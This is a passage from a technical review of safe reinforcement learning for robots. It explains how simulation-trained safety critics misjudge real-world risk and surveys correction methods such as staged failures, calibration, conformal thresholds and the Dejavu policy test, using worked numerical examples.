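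Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, change the critic's input instead of its weights. During training in many simulators, an extra network learns to summarise recent transitions as a short list of numbers, which the critic receives along with the state and action. On a slippery floor, the summary changes, which changes the risk estimates. With a correct summary, the critic in the falling example could give 0.019 or 0.087 as appropriate, instead of an average over its simulators.

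Ordinary steps can reveal the floor's properties before the robot falls, for example through small slips. If the two floors differed only in how often the robot fell, 100 steps without a fall would shift even odds to only about three to two in favour of the safer floor. Until the summary is reliable, Han and Feng evaluate actions by the worst part of the critic's predicted range of costs, relaxing this caution as transitions accumulate. Without the early caution, the policy exceeded its cost limit at first and came back under it as the summary improved.

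All the tests were in simulation. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the method's cost averaged 8.9 in unfamiliar simulated environments, compared with 11.2 for SPiDR and 35.9 for ordinary randomised physics. The argument assumes that the real robot's dynamics lie within the range of the training simulators.

The table shows which learned functions these studies update on real robots.

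| Study | Function | Where it came from | Updated on hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Safety critic | Apparently the same real arm | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | Safety critic | Real arm | Yes |
| Tonkens and colleagues | Safety margin | Approximation refined with a physical model | Yes, without learning from failures |
| *SLowRL* | Reward critic | Simulation | Yes |
| As and colleagues | Reward critic | Simulation | Yes |
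| Yin and colleagues | Reward value function | Simulation | No, only the policy adapts |
| Han and Feng | Safety critic | Simulation | No, and no hardware test |

### Caution can slow the correction

A conservative critic may be safer to start fine-tuning from but harder to improve. In *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Zhang (2023) note that, for reward critics, conservative Q-learning makes the transition from recorded data to live learning relatively safe, but too much conservatism can slow later learning. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about methods designed for fixed datasets, which is one reason they train a new policy instead of continuing with the old one.

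Conservatism doesn't reliably prevent the initial drop either. Yu and Zhang trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot on recorded data, then held its critic fixed and updated only the policy on unfamiliar data. Performance fell with both an ordinary critic and a conservative one. They fix this by discarding the critic's values after pretraining and building new ones that agree with the trained policy. This works for reward because a good policy's preferences indicate which actions are valuable. A safety critic can't be rebuilt this way, because a policy may prefer a fast stride that is also risky.

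The safety filter also makes overestimated risks harder to correct than underestimated ones. Suppose the filter rejects any stride with an estimated risk above 5%. If a stride has a true risk of 20% but an estimate of 1%, the robot keeps taking it, falls after five attempts on average, and the estimate begins to rise. If another stride has a true risk of 1% but an inflated estimate of 6%, the filter rejects it every time, so the buffer never receives the safe outcomes that would lower the estimate. The critic can then correct the estimate only by generalising from similar strides.

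Continuing the conservative training on the real robot also keeps the critic from converging to the correct value. In the falling example, an average padding of 0.0015 per update would bring the critic to about 0.114 instead of the correct 0.087, however many real transitions it receives. To calibrate the estimates, an engineer would have to reduce the padding as real data accumulates, which removes protection at the same rate as it removes the bias.

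## How can the critic be corrected without causing the failures it should prevent?

Engineers can correct a critic with fewer real failures, but every method needs informative data from the real robot. They can stage failures at low speed, learn from near misses, or use held-out real data to adjust the critic's output or threshold. They can also bypass the critic and test each new policy on recordings of an older, safer one. Researchers have tested that last approach only in simulation.

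### Two actions, both misjudged

Suppose a robot can cross a wet patch with a stride or a shuffle, and its filter rejects any action with an estimated risk above 5%. The simulation-trained critic rates the riskier of the two actions as safer.

| | Stride | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of a fall | 20% | 1% |
| Critic's estimate | 2% | 10% |
| Filter's decision | Accept | Reject |

To see how real experience changes these estimates, treat each one as the result of 100 earlier trials and average in the real ones. If falls arrive at exactly the average rate, the estimate for the stride after n real strides is

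$$\frac{2 + 0.2\,n}{100 + n}$$

The stride's estimate reaches 5% after 20 strides, four of which end in a fall. The shuffle's estimate stays at 10% because the robot never shuffles. Bringing it below 5% would take about 125 shuffles, during which the robot would fall only once or twice.

The two errors also make each other worse. Once the stride's estimate passes 5%, no action is acceptable, so a filter like SQRL's picks the one with the lowest estimate, which is still the stride. The robot keeps striding until that estimate passes the shuffle's 10%, after 80 strides and 16 falls. Overestimating the shuffle's risk therefore causes twelve extra falls.

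Letting the robot try some rejected actions would easily correct the critic's estimate for the shuffle. But the filter also rejects dangerous actions, and the critic's estimates don't distinguish these from the safe ones.

### Staged failures

Engineers can cause failures on purpose in settings where the failures do little damage. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this for Recovery RL by steering the surgical arm into obstacles. They started the arm equally often on the left and right sides of the workspace so that the critic would have to extrapolate less. About 11% of the Recovery RL transitions on this arm contained a violation, far more than careful operation would produce in ordinary work.

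The critic can learn from staged data without becoming too pessimistic. The training target in the safety Bellman equation uses the next action from the robot's current policy, not from the person or program that steered the robot into the obstacle. The critic can therefore learn where collisions happen without learning that the robot usually steers into obstacles. But the failure rate in the staged data reflects the experimenters' choices, so engineers can't use it to calibrate probabilities.

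This approach assumes that gentle failures resemble the ones the critic should prevent. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which protects the hardware but also changes the dynamics. A walking robot may recover from a trip at low speed that would make it fall at full speed. A critic trained on slow trips would then underestimate the risk of fast ones. The difference is probably small for an arm touching plastic obstacles, but even there the critic missed the collisions in the later hardware runs.

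### Near misses and safety margins

A person can often see a failure coming and stop the robot in time. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) describes a warning system built from about 25 such stopped runs. The system stores the state in which each run was stopped and raises an alarm when the robot gets close to one of these states. If a run ends in failure, engineers can label the state a few steps earlier as unsafe.

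The labels are only as accurate as the observer's judgement. Stopping a run also hides whether it would have failed, so an overcautious observer creates false alarms that no later data will correct.

In a simulated test, a quadcopter collided in 52% of 50 flights. The rate fell to 14% when the alarm triggered a backup controller that steered towards previously safe paths. With a safety critic pretrained offline as in Recovery RL, the rate was 50%. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recovery policy chose unfamiliar actions whose risk the critic underestimated. However, the comparison used only 25 failures, and Recovery RL normally trains on hundreds of violations.

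Forbidding the quadcopter to enter the flagged region worked less well, and it collided in 32% of flights. The new collisions happened at the corners of obstacles, outside the region that the original failures had marked. A correction that changes where the robot goes can therefore make the data it was based on out of date. Feldman and colleagues avoided this by leaving the original policy in control until an alarm went off. They also report improved safety in 30 flights with a real quadcopter, using human labels on video from a photorealistic simulator. That result is for a whole control system and doesn't measure a critic's calibration.

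Continuous safety margins can make each safe run more informative. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes the usual choice, a signed distance to the set of failure states. For a walking robot, the margin might be the difference between its tilt and 45 degrees, the angle at which it falls.

Suppose the worst tilt during a walk averages 20 degrees in simulation and 30 degrees on the real robot, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees in both. If the tilts follow a normal distribution, the real robot falls in about 0.6% of walks and has a 54% chance of completing 100 walks without falling. Those 100 walks could easily reveal no error in a critic trained only on falls. A critic that predicts the worst tilt would be wrong by about 10 degrees on average, and ten walks would be enough to reveal the error.

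This requires a margin that shrinks before a failure and a sensor that can measure it on the real robot. The margin for tilt does shrink, but a robot hand's grip may give no measurable warning before an object slips. Converting margins into probabilities also requires an assumption about rare, extreme cases. If large tilts are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the real risk could be several times 0.6%.

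### Adjusting the critic's output

If a critic ranks actions correctly but gives the wrong probabilities, engineers can correct its output without retraining the network. They record estimates and outcomes on the real robot, as for a reliability table, and fit a function that converts each estimate into an observed failure rate. The function is *monotone*, which means that a higher estimate never becomes a lower one. One common form has only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

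$$f(Q) = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{Q}{1-Q} + b\right), \qquad a > 0$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, an estimate of 2% becomes 8.4% and an estimate of 10% becomes 33%. Fitting two numbers takes much less data than retraining a network, but the data must still include failures among the cases the critic rated as safe. The method also assumes that conditions during use match those during calibration.

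Engineers can attach an error margin to the corrected probability. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) groups predictions into bins and bounds the calibration error in each bin. In simulated racing-car and cart-pole tasks, these bounds contained the error measured on test data about 96% of the time. The paper also notes that unsafe examples are costly to obtain from physical systems.

Like uniform padding, a monotone adjustment never raises a lower estimate above a higher one, so any threshold that rejects the stride also rejects the shuffle. If the calibration data contains equally many of each, the best monotone fit assigns both a risk of 10.5%, the average of their actual fall rates of 20% and 1%. The critic is then perfectly calibrated on these cases, since 10.5% of them end in a fall, but it is useless for choosing between the two actions. Correcting the order requires further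 training or an input that better distinguishes them.

### Choosing a threshold from real failures

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can set the filter's threshold without assuming that the critic's estimates are accurate probabilities. Engineers collect n unsafe cases that played no part in training, record the critic's estimate for each, and sort the estimates from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share δ of future unsafe cases, they set the threshold at the estimate in position

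$$k = \lfloor \delta\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and reject every action with an estimate at or above it. If the next unsafe case comes from the same distribution as the others, its estimate is equally likely to take any place in the order. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

For this to work, k must be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. A 5% miss rate requires 19 unsafe cases and a 1% miss rate requires 99. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to driver warnings and robotic grasping. A robot that falls in 2% of its runs needs about 950 runs to produce the 19 falls required for a 5% miss rate. Engineers could stage failures instead, but then the guarantee would cover only failures like the staged ones.

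The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 failures and a target miss rate of 5%, there is about a 14% chance that the threshold misses more than 10% of unsafe cases.

A poor critic can meet the same target by rejecting more safe actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that appeared in a different place each time. They calibrated three filters to miss 2% of hazards. One used a world model's internal representation, another used a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the third had its own image network trained only on safety labels.

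| Filter's input | Hazards missed | Hazards caused by the block missed | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety network | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Each of the three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, but the first missed 15% of those caused by the block. Mootz and colleagues then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair because the world model's representation omitted the block, so no threshold could have separated the two scenes. The filter with its own safety network made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

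The calibration data in this test came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work. A change in the kinds of failure can weaken such a guarantee considerably. Feldman and colleagues bound the extra miss rate by

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(2d - d^2)$$

where d is the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions of failures. With 25 calibration failures and d = 0.1, a target miss rate of 5% could become 23%. In their simulated tests, changing how often the quadcopter hit different pillars did little harm as long as the calibration data included both kinds of collision. If the data left out one kind, the miss rate rose sharply as that kind became more common.

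Simulated failures are easy to collect, but they can't reliably correct a critic trained in simulation. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) takes one state from each recorded run and labels it by simulating the safe policy from there. If the simulated floor has too much grip, the calibration labels will be wrong in the same direction as the critic. Even a threshold set on the real robot may become inaccurate over time. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* lists force-sensor drift over sessions of several hours as a challenge for future hardware tests.

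### Adjusting the threshold during use

Some methods use prediction errors during operation, so they don't have to wait for a failure. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) starts with a critic that predicts a safety margin. After each step, the method compares the critic's prediction with the value implied by the next observation. If the predictions are repeatedly too optimistic, the filter requires a larger margin before it accepts an action.

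In a simulated driving task, a fixed threshold led to an average of 140 unsafe steps per 1,000. With a target error rate of 20%, the adaptive threshold reduced this to 36, and the car reached about as many goals as before. In a simpler task with random changes to the car's speed and steering, unsafe steps fell from 3.4 to 2.4 out of about 600.

However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the critic's value was too low, so these figures don't directly count collisions. Their guarantee also concerns the learned value. If the critic gives high safety values to both a dangerous state and the one after it, the method detects little error because the two predictions agree. A measured margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, can reveal some of these mistakes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also uses live observations, but to estimate a world model's prediction error and lower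 overconfident safety values.

### Dejavu: testing a policy before it runs

Tangri and Calliess (November 2026) propose Dejavu, a method that doesn't require an accurate critic. It starts with a *baseline* policy that already works safely on the real system and a *candidate* policy trained in simulation to replace it. Dejavu uses recordings of the baseline to estimate the candidate's cost on the real system before the candidate runs there.

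The estimate uses importance weighting to correct for the change of policy. Tangri and Calliess calculate a weighted cost for each recorded run:

$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(\rho_{0:t},\, \rho_{\max})\; c_t$$

Here c is the cost at each step and H is the number of steps in the run. The weight ρ₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities up to step t, and ρ_max caps it. If the cap never takes effect, the average of X is the candidate's expected real cost over H steps.

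The test then works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. Let Y be the weighted cost and m the cost limit, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The capital K starts at 1 and changes after each run:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big)$$

The size of each bet, λ, depends only on earlier runs. Low costs increase the capital and high costs reduce it. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the capital has at most a probability α of *ever* reaching 1/α. Engineers can therefore check the result after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. In terms of an upper confidence bound U on the cost, the candidate passes when

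$$U_n + c_{>H} \le \ell$$

where c_{>H} is the most that costs after step H could add, and ℓ is the cost limit.

Dejavu also divides a total error budget among all future tests. With the published settings, the chance that any deployed policy ever exceeds the limit is at most 10%, including a 2.5% allowance for a mistake about the initial policy. The first test may use about 1.9 percentage points of this budget, so the capital has to grow 53-fold for a candidate to pass that test.

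The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The cost of each step lies between zero and a known maximum.
- The cumulative weight never exceeds ρ_max. The baseline must therefore sometimes take every action that the candidate might take.
- Nobody uses real data or test results from the current baseline to train or choose the candidate. Engineers who fine-tune a candidate on those recordings can't also use them for the test.
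- The initial policy is safe, either by design or because its own real runs have passed a similar test.

None of these requires an accurate simulator. With a poor simulator, candidates need more real data to pass, or never pass. The method assumes independent runs with fixed starting conditions and dynamics, which would not hold for a robot whose motors wear out.

All three benchmarks are simulated. In each, Tangri and Calliess trained candidates in a deliberately optimistic simulator and used a second simulator in place of the real environment.

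| Benchmark | What incurs a cost | How the "real" environment differs | Average "real" steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | Motor gain 10–30% higher, less damping, slightly lower mass | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal | Entering a hazard area | Motor gain 10–30% higher, less damping, actions delayed by one step | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake | Stepping on an icy tile | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

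Across 20 training runs per benchmark, Dejavu kept violations within its error budget and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less, even though the researchers tuned its penalty for each "real" environment. An older testing method was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. Training directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often produced policies that exceeded the cost limit.

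The second assumption didn't hold exactly. The average weight would be 1 if the cap never took effect, but it was 0.80 in HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 in PointGoal and 0.98 in IcyLake. Capping can only make the estimated cost too low. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step, the bound on this bias in HalfCheetahVelocity would be 20, four times the cost limit of 5. The actual bias was probably much smaller, because the bound assumes the maximum cost at every step. But the theorem doesn't fully cover the good results in HalfCheetahVelocity, which come from experiments.

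### Why Dejavu needs so much data

At 50 steps a second, 9.57 million steps would take a real robot about 53 hours. That covers a whole sequence of tests and the check of the initial policy, but a single test can also be expensive. Tangri and Calliess prove that the average number of runs a candidate needs to pass is at least

$$2 \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \frac{\Gamma}{s}$$

where s is the gap between the limit and the candidate's estimated cost, and Γ is roughly the largest possible X minus the limit. In HalfCheetahVelocity, a candidate with a cost of 4 against the limit of 5 would need at least 2,100 runs of 1,000 steps in the first test. The experiments allowed only 1,024 new runs per test, so many safe candidates would fail. A longer effective horizon increases the largest possible X, and with it the amount of data required.

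Fewer runs are needed if the only failure that counts is a fall that ends the run, because X then can't exceed ρ_max, which is about 2.7 in these experiments. Even so, approving a candidate with a 2% risk of falling against a 5% limit would take at least 700 runs on average. The baseline might fall during those runs, but the test adds no falls because the baseline would have had the same risk in ordinary work.

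Long runs and large policy changes also make the weights more uneven, so a few runs dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess show that the variance of the logarithm of each step's weight is about 2D, where D is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Doubling the change in these probabilities roughly quadruples D. The variances add up over the run. If the logarithm of the total weight is roughly normal and there is no cap, n recorded runs are worth only about n·e^(−2Dt) equally weighted runs for estimating a cost at step t. The table shows this number for 1,000 recorded runs.

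| Size of policy change | Cost at step 100 | Cost at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (D = 0.001) | 819 runs | 549 runs |
| Twice as large (D = 0.004) | 449 runs | 91 runs |
| Four times as large (D = 0.016) | 41 runs | Less than one run |

The cap limits this loss but can bias the estimate. Dejavu therefore penalises candidates during training for differing from the baseline, which favours small changes.

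This makes it hard to approve an action that the critic has wrongly rejected. Suppose a safe baseline always takes a detour around the wet patch. Its recordings contain no evidence about shuffling across it, so Dejavu can't approve a candidate that shuffles. If the baseline shuffled in 5% of runs, with one crossing per run, a cap of 2.7 would let the next candidate shuffle in about 14%. Two further approvals, each with new recordings, could raise this to 37% and then 100%. But someone would have to let the robot shuffle in the first 5% of runs before any real data showed that shuffling was safe.
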